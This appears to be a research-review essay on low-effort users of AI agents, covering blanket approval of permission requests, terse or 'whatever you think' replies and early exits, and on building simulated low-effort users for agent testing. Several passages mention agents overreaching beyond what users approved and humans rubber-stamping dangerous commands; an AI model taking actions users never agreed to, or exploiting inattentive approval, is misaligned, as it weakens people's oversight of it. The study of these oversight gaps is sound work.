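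Some users tell the agent to stop asking, which a straightlining survey respondent cannot do. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Approval rates leave these sessions out, so they understate how much people authorize without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them, 80 of which involved automatic approval.

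### "Whatever you think"

Krosnick listed answering "don't know" among the habits of satisficers, and some users of agents seem to avoid decisions in the same way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents. It describes one user type, the "vague requester", who leaves the task underspecified and delegates decisions to the agent. The most common type was the opposite, an "expert nitpicker" who keeps correcting the agent's work.

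But many users who answer "don't know" are telling the truth. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested agents on 518 vague search requests, each with a hidden description of what the user wanted. Depending on the model, 60 to 70% of single clarifying questions asked for something the description didn't specify. The share was highest for questions about location, at 75 to 87%. The users were simulated, but a real person with no location in mind couldn't give a more useful answer either. Other questions are too technical for users to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a question about the internal state of a cache manager.

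Users may also have already answered the agent's question, in which case a curt reply is weak evidence of how much effort they generally make. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test with simulated users, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an inattentive simulated user that dismisses 20% of clarifying questions with one of four replies, which mix different behaviours. "Just go with your best guess" is a plausible low-effort answer, but "I don't remember exactly" could come from someone who is trying hard. In another reply, the user admits to not paying attention, which few inattentive people would do. The 20% rate is an assumption, not an estimate from real users.

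People often reply properly when a question is sensible and they know the answer. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals queried a medical database in ordinary language. They and the agent resolved 40 of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 of them in a single round. The professionals knew they were in a study and may have been more patient than usual, but the result suggests a simulated user shouldn't answer "whatever" to everything.

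### Yes to a leading question

An agent usually words a confirmation request so that "yes" moves the task forward, as in "I'll refund the card ending in 4417, is that right?" A user who wants to finish has the same reason to agree as a satisficing respondent, and perhaps a stronger one, because "no" will bring more questions. Pollsters can use reverse-coded statements to detect habitual agreement, but an agent would seem broken if it asked a customer the opposite question a minute later.

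Developers could instead vary the wording between users. Half would see "Shall I cancel the order?" and the other half "Shall I keep the order?" Suppose a share p says yes to anything, and a fraction a of the others want to cancel. The shares answering yes are

Y₁ = p + (1 − p)a and Y₂ = p + (1 − p)(1 − a),

which add up to 1 + p. If 80% said yes to the first question and 35% to the second, p would be 15%. The calculation assumes that nobody habitually says no and that careful users answer according to their wishes under either wording. It requires many users in the same situation, but no repeated questions to any one of them.

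### Reading time

A reply that arrives faster than anyone could read the message is good evidence of low effort, as it is in a survey. The two-second rule for rating-scale questions doesn't work here, because an agent's message may contain five words or 500. A limit would have to depend on the message's length, and it would still miss a user who did something else for a few minutes before typing "ok".

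*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) measured reading time in an experiment where 180 paid Prolific participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation immediately. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

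People who had answered the agent's questions reviewed its recommendations for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for the others. The recommendations were about 200 words long, so they had enough time to read one through but little time to check it against the requirements. They also accepted more faulty recommendations unchanged, 52% against 39%. The agent's questions seem to have made people less careful, even though they felt better understood.

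Part of the increase in acceptance probably came from the recommendations themselves, which followed people's preferences when the assistant had asked about them and randomly chosen preferences when it hadn't. People who answered questions therefore had less to object to. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% against 61%). They named the error in a smaller share of the faulty recommendations (30% against 38%), but that difference was not significant.

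A comparison among the people who answered questions is more informative. They named the error in 23% of cases when a question had covered that part of the decision, and in 37% when none had. A better match with their preferences doesn't easily explain why they would overlook a missed deadline. Zheng and colleagues had also considered that questions might make people look more closely at the topics they covered, but the result was the opposite.

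### Unanswered questions and early exits

A user may stop answering an agent because they have said enough, whereas someone who abandons a survey has usually lost interest. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 Prolific participants described a picture so that an image generator could reproduce it. An assistant asked them up to 15 questions, one at a time, and they could stop at any time. Each participant worked with an ordinary language model in some rounds and with a version trained to ask more useful questions in others.

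People answered fewer questions per round with the trained assistant (2.81) than with the ordinary one (4.90), but their answers were about 17 words longer on average and the resulting images were closer to the target. Treating unanswered questions as a sign of low effort would therefore be misleading here. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have communicated enough. Their simulated impatient user does not capture this because it quits at random.

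The experiment did not test whether people answer only one of several questions, because the assistant never asked two at once. A blank in a survey shows exactly which item the respondent skipped, but a user who replies "blue" to three questions in a conversation may have missed the other two or may think that an earlier message already covered them.

Leaving altogether is even harder to interpret, because a user may leave when the task is done, when doing it by hand is quicker, or when a meeting has started. Those who leave may also be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues rated the sessions they captured at 73.2 out of 100 for success on average, but calculated that the average would fall to 65.9 if another 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, and to 51.2 if another 30% had. Survey software normally records people who start and don't finish, so panel researchers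 at least know how many there are.

### What users have at stake

Survey panelists get paid for finishing a survey, regardless of their answers. Users of an AI agent have to live with a wrong order or a broken program, so many are attentive to the results. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted or pushed back after about half of all prompts, with corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These developers had chosen to publish their sessions and may be unusually engaged, but this kind of pushback has no equivalent in survey responses.

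Users also say they save their effort for decisions that matter, whereas straightliners answer every question the same way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

People don't always review an agent's actions carefully when the stakes are high. Wu and colleagues found that developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference persisted after adjusting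 for how often and how long people had used agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports that when 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

A realistic low-effort user therefore wants something, ignores the steps towards it, and objects when the result is visibly wrong. Survey data can help model only how such a user ignores the steps.

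### How agents create low effort

A questionnaire puts the same burden on every respondent, but an agent's behaviour can change how much effort its user makes. Users complain most often about frequent requests. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that agents defeat their purpose of speeding up work if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, didn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time".

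The wording of requests matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed approval systems and found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine but can authorize anything hidden in the script. Reading such a request more slowly wouldn't help much, so approving it at a glance is partly a reasonable response to a bad question, which survey researchers would treat as a flaw in the questionnaire.

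An agent that asks more often may be safer, but only if the user reads the questions. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested their company's assistant on tasks that could lead it to do something the user hadn't agreed to. It avoided doing so in 94% of runs, compared with 59 to 75% for ordinary models with basic instructions. It also needed more replies from the user, 0.82 per run against 0.23 to 0.50 for the ordinary models. The simulated user always answered according to its declared wishes. If it had approved everything instead, the assistant would have sent many of the messages it held back for confirmation.

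### Measuring effort without repeated questions

Even-odd consistency and the synonym index compare a person's answers to similar questions, which conversations rarely contain. The longest run of identical answers is easy to compute for approvals but hard to interpret. A user who read every request and refused 3% of them on their merits would still approve all of the next 20 requests about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

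A long run of approvals is stronger evidence of carelessness when bad requests are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players made an average of ten decisions per play. Ten randomly chosen commands would include no threat only 1.6% of the time, so a player who approved all ten almost certainly missed at least one. In 7% of plays, the player approved every command.

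Researchers can also compare whole conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe how each user made requests, responded and gave background information, then groups similar descriptions. The share of conversations in each group gives a profile of how users behave. This could show how common terse or vague users are, but not whether they read the agent's messages, because a transcript doesn't record what users read.

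Planting an error is still the most direct way to test whether users read the agent's messages. A developer can have the agent propose the wrong item and count how many users object, provided that the proposal has no real effect. The error needs to be obvious to anyone who reads the message, for the same reason that a bogus survey item needs to be absurd.

### Why panel rates don't apply

Blanket approval and leaving replies unread are the best survey behaviours to simulate, because people have been shown to do both when using agents. Habitual agreement and partial answers are plausible enough to simulate, but we still need to measure how often they occur among agent users. Users who say "whatever you think" may honestly not know, and users who leave early may be satisfied, so simulating these behaviours first requires a way to distinguish those cases from low effort.

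A developer cannot copy the rate of any of these habits from a survey panel. The 7% of plays in which Wauters found universal approval is close to the 6.9% of Gallup's probability panel who gave unusually long runs of identical answers, but this is a coincidence, because the first figure counts plays of a game full of threats and the second counts people answering ordinary questions. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is calculated over individual requests, so a few heavy users could dominate it.

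Even for one behaviour, the rate depends on the setting. Players of the game missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The commands differed, and so did people's expectations, since the players knew they were looking for threats.

Surveys of users also have the usual problems of surveys. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 for finishing too quickly, all from people recruited through social media and referrals and none from Prolific. Their 64% figure therefore describes people who took their time over a questionnaire, and may be too low for developers in general.

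Nearly all of these approval rates also come from software developers, who may see hundreds of requests in a session. A retail customer like Mei Davis, who has one water bottle to return, might see two. She could still approve them without reading, but not because of fatigue from repeated requests.

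## How well language models imitate careless and low-effort people

Researchers have hardly tested the obvious way to simulate a low-effort user, which is to tell a language model to behave like one. They have compared models with ordinary survey respondents and with people playing customers, and they have told models to do badly at maths, but they have rarely told a model to stop paying attention. The evidence so far suggests that models are attentive and cooperative by default, and that instructions to behave otherwise often change how they write more than what they do.

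### Answering questionnaires

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had rated 68 statements about changes at work, their job engagement and their own performance. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, job level and years with the employer, and was asked to answer the whole questionnaire as each person would.

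The models used less of the scale than the employees did, even though the prompt told them to use the full range. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had added that instruction after several models kept choosing the midpoint in pilot runs. The standard deviation of each respondent's answers averaged 1.19 points among the employees and 0.79 among the simulated respondents. Employees chose an endpoint for about 27% of statements and the midpoint for 21%, while the models averaged about 5% and 38%.

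The models' answers depended on what the statements meant, although their crowding around the midpoint may look like the work of a careless respondent who picks mostly from the middle. In a test of 31 of the models, answers to statements worded in opposite directions had an average correlation of −0.52. Careless respondents, who ignore the wording, would produce a correlation near zero if they clicked at random and a positive one if they straightlined.

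When 30 employees rated the questionnaire statement "I don't like changes" on a five-point scale, eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. GPT-5.4-mini simulated these people 20 times each and answered 2 in 552 of 560 cases. Its average was almost exactly right, but its answers showed almost none of the differences between people.

Most of the other models' answers varied more from person to person, but only because the models gave too much weight to one detail in the profiles, a rating of how relevant the employee found the changes at work. The correlation between this rating and disliking change averaged −0.72 among the simulated employees, compared with −0.14 among the real ones. Careless respondents do nearly the opposite, answering without reading the details.

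A classifier trained to tell simulated respondents from real employees did so almost perfectly for every language model, with a median AUC of 0.99. It could not tell the employees from respondents generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces how often people choose each option and how their answers are related. The copula had an advantage because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had fitted it to the same employees. When they fitted it to other employees, it scored 0.82 out of 1 for overall similarity to the human data, about the same as the best language model at 0.81. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

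A developer who only wants careless questionnaire answers has little reason to use a language model, because a few lines of code can repeat one option, cycle through 1-2-3-4-5, or draw from the option probabilities that Ulitzsch and colleagues estimated for careless students. Language models become necessary when the simulated user has to write sentences.

As of late 2026, no paper on the preprint server arXiv seems to have compared the answers of a language model told to fill in a questionnaire carelessly with those of real careless respondents. The closest is *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), which applies the theory of satisficing to the models themselves. It argues that a model labelling text, like a survey respondent, can produce an answer that looks sufficient without much engagement.

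Models have some habits that look like satisficing. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), an audit of simulated survey answers in several fields, cites evidence that models' answers change with the order and labelling of the options. A simulated respondent could show an order effect like the one Mercer measured at Pew without being told to be careless. But the size of the effect would depend on the model, not on how many people answer without reading the questions, so it can't replace a rate measured in people.

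Simulated respondents can be useful when only the group's answers matter. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) examines what human evidence would justify trusting, correcting or abandoning simulated consumers. It cites an early success in which GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, produced answers that correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. A model can match a group this well without reproducing any individual's careless answers.

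### Asking for more human answers

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried two remedies on six of the models. In the first, they instructed the models to use the extremes of the scale, vary their answers as a real person would, and avoid being too agreeable or consistent. This raised the standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.99, which closed a little under half of the gap with humans. Extreme answers rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 27% for humans. The tendency to agree regardless of content moved further from the human level, and overall similarity barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.68.

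The second remedy, showing each model the complete answers of three real employees, had almost no effect, and the standard deviation was 0.81 afterwards. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, had no clear effect on similarity either.

The instruction made the models spread their answers more widely, but the correlations between statements matched the human ones no better than before. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the problem is structural and doesn't come from the prompt. One instruction and three examples aren't enough to establish that, especially since the instruction partly worked.

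### Playing a weak pupil

To imitate a careless user, a model must be able to make mistakes on request. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play a middle-school pupil who is bad at maths. In early trials, a one-sentence description of the pupil's ability made no difference, so the final prompt listed specific failings, such as adding wrongly, missing key information and giving up quickly, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. Each model answered 100 word problems, and the researchers averaged three runs. In a further test, they told the models to check whether the answer suited a weak pupil and to revise it.

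| Model | Correct with no role | Correct as a weak pupil | Correct after revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the paper's results, accuracy fell by 12 to 29 percentage points before any revision for four of the seven models, although the introduction states that most models' accuracy fell by less than 5%.

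The most relevant result for simulated users comes from o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Its strong and weak pupils sounded different, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the contrast at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, but both pupils got 99% of the problems right. Models playing the weak pupil often made an error and then corrected it, o1 more than the others. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that once a model has made a mistake, its training to notice and repair mistakes overrides the role. A simulated customer with this habit might write "um, I guess so?" and still reject the wrong item, so the agent would never face the consequences of a careless approval.

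Adding a second trait weakened the first in some models. The accuracy of Claude 3.5's weak pupil rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%, depending on the background, when the prompt also gave the pupil a racial background. Simulated customers often have several traits. Mei Davis, for example, is in debt, sad and very terse, and an instruction to be inattentive might have less effect when combined with these traits.

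This is only indirect evidence about carelessness, because a weak pupil may try hard and a careless customer may be able to compare two prices. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study also did not compare the simulated pupils with real ones, so we cannot tell whether Claude's 27% after revision was more realistic than its 74%.

### Playing a customer

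In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people through Prolific to play τ-bench's simulated customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

To compare the models with the people, they built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six components describe behaviour: how users write (D1), how they give information (D2), how they express doubt and ask questions (D3), and how they react when things go wrong (D4). Each component averages several measures. If a simulator has the value M on a measure and people have the value H, the score is

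Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, people wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (29.0 + 1.0), or about 7. People were polite in 15.3% of turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of about 48.

The fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds. Tasks fall into five groups by difficulty, and the expected calibration error is

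ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, and the two p's are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The sixth component uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the average of all six:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6.

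Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four smaller models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent.

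In one retail task, the agent asked a customer for his name and postcode, and the order number if he had it. The human participant playing the customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying polite and going along with the agent's mistakes.

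The human reply in this example has only three words, so it counts as a short turn, but it answers both of the agent's main questions. The 29.0% of short turns therefore can't be used to estimate low effort. The rest of the index doesn't measure attention either. The closest measure counts turns that contain only an acknowledgement, such as "ok" or "sure", which doesn't show whether the user had read the message. A simulator could score well on the index and still read far more carefully than people do.

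Participants did show one possible sign of inattention, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. The benchmark may be too strict in some of these cases, and in others a participant may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong thing. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because participants saw what the agent told them but not the final database.

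### A prompt for difficult customers

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would help. They compared the usual prompt on 50 tasks with a persona prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
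| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Expected calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The persona prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also doubled how often the simulator expressed uncertainty, which had been about right, and made it express emotion less often, despite the instruction to show frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points.

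Nearly all of this fall came from two components, the reaction to errors (from 73.6 to 50.1) and the calibration of success rates. The reaction score is unreliable because it counts rare behaviour, and the Dice formula magnifies small differences between rare things. For example, a drop in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers their Dice score from 100 to 70, although 1% of the turns in 50 conversations is probably fewer than ten turns. The increase in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because it means the agent's success rates with simulated users moved further from its success rates with people.

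The experiment provides little evidence about low effort in particular. The prompt included no instruction to skim or to approve things unread, and two of its instructions, to ask clarifying questions and to push back, require more attention than usual. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a small initial experiment that doesn't rule out success with other prompts.

### Who causes the failures

Agents may also fail in different ways with people than with simulated customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Lost in Simulation*, using 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. They first ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

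With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, compared with 50% in the simulated runs. The averages are close because larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The expected calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

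The gap on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵), so some tasks in this group may have failed by chance and would have succeeded more often in new simulated runs too. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap on the moderately difficult tasks, although each difficulty level contained only three tasks.

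The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. The user alone caused 28 of the failures with people (62.2%) and 18 of those with simulated customers (40.0%). The agent alone caused 11 of the failures with people and 22 of those with simulated customers. If these shares applied to all failures, users alone would cause about a third of all conversations with people to fail, and about a fifth of those with simulated customers. The samples are too small to measure the difference precisely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

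Seshadri and colleagues attribute the human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance with the instructions. A low-effort user would produce some of these errors, for example by leaving out the second of two requests. But the categories don't separate people who skimmed the task from people who read a complicated task carefully and got it wrong.

Users' lack of effort is also not the only reason agents fail with people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, and it may come from how the agent handles the dialect. A developer who lowers a simulated user's effort until the agent fails as often as it does with people could therefore be using low effort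 to reproduce failures that dialect caused.

The simulated customers were again too polite, using polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. They wrote about as many words per turn as people did, 13.4 compared with roughly 12 or 13. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding about short turns, because the same average can come from different mixes of long and short turns. A customer who alternates between 24 words and two words averages 13, as does one who always writes 13, so a developer who matched only the average length would miss the terse replies.

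An instruction to use polite expressions at most once or twice brought success rates with simulated users closer to those with African American Vernacular English speakers, but further from those with Standard American English speakers.

### Who played the human customers

The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues were probably more careful than an unfiltered group would have been. GPT-5 graded every conversation and the survey after it, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 80 out of 100. One criterion was whether the participant had followed the task instructions with reasonable effort, so the data probably excludes anyone who typed "ok" to every message and left early.

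This filter may have removed many conversations. To test the grader, GPT-5, one of the researchers judged 51 conversations by hand and found 11 inadequate. GPT-5 rejected 15, including nine of those 11. These 51 conversations may not be typical, and some of the rejected participants may not have been careless, since inventing facts also counted against them. But if the filter removed a similar share overall, the human figures of 29.0% short turns and 63.6% success describe the more diligent participants. With everyone included, the gap between people and simulators might well be wider.

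The lower human success rate in *Lost in Simulation* fits this explanation, because Seshadri and colleagues describe no such filter. But this support is weak, since they also used a less capable agent and different tasks.

Both studies also paid participants to play customers with assigned tasks. The participants had no order of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than real customers. On the other hand, they had written instructions, and Seshadri and colleagues told them to complete every request, whereas a real customer may forget one or decide it isn't worth the trouble. The human baseline in these studies therefore comes from paid role-players, and it is unknown how closely they resemble inattentive customers.

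### Why inattention is hard to prompt

None of these studies directly tested the causes of these results, but there are some plausible ones. Most simulators are instruction-tuned, meaning developers have trained them further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This training rewards a model for using everything relevant in the text it receives. In the maths experiment, models playing a strong pupil also scored about the same as models with no role, so competence seems to be the default, which a weak performance has to override.

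A language model processes the agent's whole message before it writes a word, so it can't skip the second paragraph as a careless customer might. To play that customer, it has to work out what she would have missed and then write a reply that ignores it. The conscripts whom Goldammer and colleagues told to give the opposite of their true answers were in a similar position, because they had to work out each true answer before reversing it.

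The simulator also has the full task description at every turn. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study could see it beside the chat too, but people can skim a description or forget to look at it again.

Models also tend to exaggerate the traits they are assigned. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model treats a detailed profile as one consistent direction, such as "hardworking", and answers every statement accordingly. Something similar may happen in conversation. In an exchange task that did not call for drama, the customer played by GPT-4o wondered whether he was cursed with bad luck and crossed his fingers while giving an email address. The human participant playing the same customer just gave a name and postcode.

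Real users' inattention comes and goes, and they rarely mention it. A model instructed to be inattentive may instead write about being distracted in every message while keeping track of every detail. Withholding part of the agent's message from the model would avoid this, because the model can't use text it never received.

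## How to build and check a low-effort simulated user

To build a low-effort simulated user, the developer chooses a mechanism that produces low effort, sets how often it applies, decides whether the agent can still get all the information it needs, and checks the result against real people.

### Choosing a mechanism

| Mechanism | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Wording and tone | The model still reads and answers carefully |
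| Modules around a cooperative simulator | Which messages become short, cut off or angry | Nothing changes except what a module alters |
| Random dismissive replies | The share of questions that get no useful answer | Every user is equally careless throughout |
| Impatience rule | When the user stops answering | Users stop at random, not because they have said enough |
| Model trained on real users' messages | The general mix of behaviour | It has no separate setting for effort |

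A persona prompt is the easiest option to build but may have little effect on the agent's performance. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* tested a prompt that described an impatient user who writes incomplete messages. On hotel, restaurant, taxi and train bookings, the prompt lowered one agent's success rate only from 93.5% to 92.4%, while separate modules that produced the same two habits lowered it from 92.7% to 80.1%. The larger drop doesn't prove that the modules are more realistic.

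The modular design starts from a cooperative simulator like τ-bench's. A program splits the user's goal into pieces of information. For a customer who wants to change a flight from Atlanta to Philadelphia, the pieces are the customer's ID, the route, the wish for the cheapest economy flight, the new date, and the refund method. After each message, a second model, the state tracker, marks which pieces the user has given.

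Two modules then degrade the messages. One rewrites a full sentence as a very brief one, so that "I want to reserve a train for 2 people" becomes "Book train, 2". It imitates five examples picked at random from real chat logs. The other cuts a message off at a random point ("I want to res"), as if the user had pressed send too early. The tracker then puts the lost information back on the list of things to say.

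Another module can make the simulated user angry when the agent reports a failure, or when the user has given all the information and the task is still unfinished. Each such event raises the chance of an outburst, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation. This makes the user harder to deal with but not less attentive, since people can read closely while angry.

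Brief messages don't make the user inattentive either. The simulator reads the agent's whole message and writes a complete reply before the module shortens it, so "Book train, 2" still contains both facts. A developer could add inattention with another module between the agent and the simulator that passes on only the agent's first sentence or last question. The module would also have to delete the rest from the stored conversation, or the simulator would read it on the next turn.

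In every comparison, people judged the modular simulator's incomplete messages more realistic than the prompted simulator's, but they didn't compare either simulator with real users. The examples from chat logs show what terse messages look like, but not how often people send them.

A simpler method is to have the simulated user dismiss questions at random. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the inattentive user brushes off each clarifying question with a fixed probability, set to 0.2 in the main test and between 0.3 and 0.9 in further tests. The agent predicts the user's answers before deciding whether to ask, but its predictions don't allow for dismissals, so the design also tests what happens when a user makes less effort than the agent predicts.

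A single probability sets how careless the simulated users are, so a developer can raise it until the agent starts to fail. But all the users are equally careless, and each reply is independent of the one before. If the probability p of dismissing a question is 0.2, about 11% of users would dismiss none of ten questions, and only one in ten million would dismiss all ten. In surveys, people who are careless from start to finish are far more common than that. The design also leaves out users who approve things without reading them, because none of its stock replies approves anything specific.

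An impatience rule controls when the user stops answering. M R and colleagues drew the number of questions n that each impatient user would answer from the distribution

P(n ≤ b) = (b/B)^α,

where B is the maximum number of questions. If α is 1, every stopping point is equally likely, and a higher α makes late ones more likely. M R and colleagues chose 1.5 by judgement. Until the user stops, it answers exactly what the assistant asks and volunteers nothing.

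The people in the same study were much less patient than the rule's simulated users. They gave a median of three answers per round, and the middle half of rounds had between one and five. With B set to the study's limit of 15, the rule gives a median of ten, and only 19% of simulated users stop by the fifth question, whereas about three quarters of the human rounds had ended by then. Setting α to about 0.43 would reproduce the human median.

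Even a better α would not explain why people stopped sooner with the more useful assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that simulated patience could depend on how much the user still has to communicate. A state tracker already records this, so a developer could make the simulated user more likely to leave as the list of unsent information gets shorter.

Models trained on real conversations learn their habits from people. UserLM-8b, for example, was trained on WildChat, a large collection of chats with language models. When Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators, UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing tasks, although its training data overlapped with the test data. But a developer can't easily make such a model more or less careless. It also learns how much effort people made with one particular assistant, and they might have behaved differently with another.

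Trained simulators may also portray individual users poorly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026; not the User-Sim Index team) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people made apps, games and other products with an agent. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users, scored 82 out of 100 for resembling real users as a group but only 61, the lowest of the six, for keeping to each user's own goal, requirements and manner. It also received less information about each user than some of the others, which may explain part of the difference.

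### Setting the numbers

The following specification combines modules with a chance of low effort that grows during the conversation. All of its numbers are illustrative.

1. Draw an effort class for each user, with 90% attentive and 10% low-effort.
2. Give attentive users a 2% chance of a low-effort reply to any question. For low-effort users, make the chance at the k-th question P(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 0.5k)).
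3. When the draw produces a low-effort reply, match it to the agent's message. The user says "yes" to a request for approval and "whatever you think" to an open question, and answers only the first of several questions.
4. Give the user a separate chance, say 80%, of objecting when the final result is visibly wrong.

A program should make these draws, because a language model told to be careless 27% of the time may not keep to that rate. The fourth rule is separate because people who approve an agent's requests without reading them may still care about the result.

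| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low-effort reply | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% |

In the formula, the 3 sets the starting chance of a low-effort reply and the 0.5 sets how fast that chance rises. Over six questions, a low-effort user gives 1.5 low-effort replies on average, and 15% of these users give none. A fixed probability of about 25% would produce the same average, but it would make a low-effort reply to the first question three times as likely.

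This curve describes someone who gets tired, so it has little effect in short conversations. If the agent asks two questions, only 19% of low-effort users give any low-effort replies. A developer testing a retail agent would also need a class of users who are careless from the start. Replacing the 3 with 0.5, for example, raises the chance of a low-effort reply to the first question to 50%.

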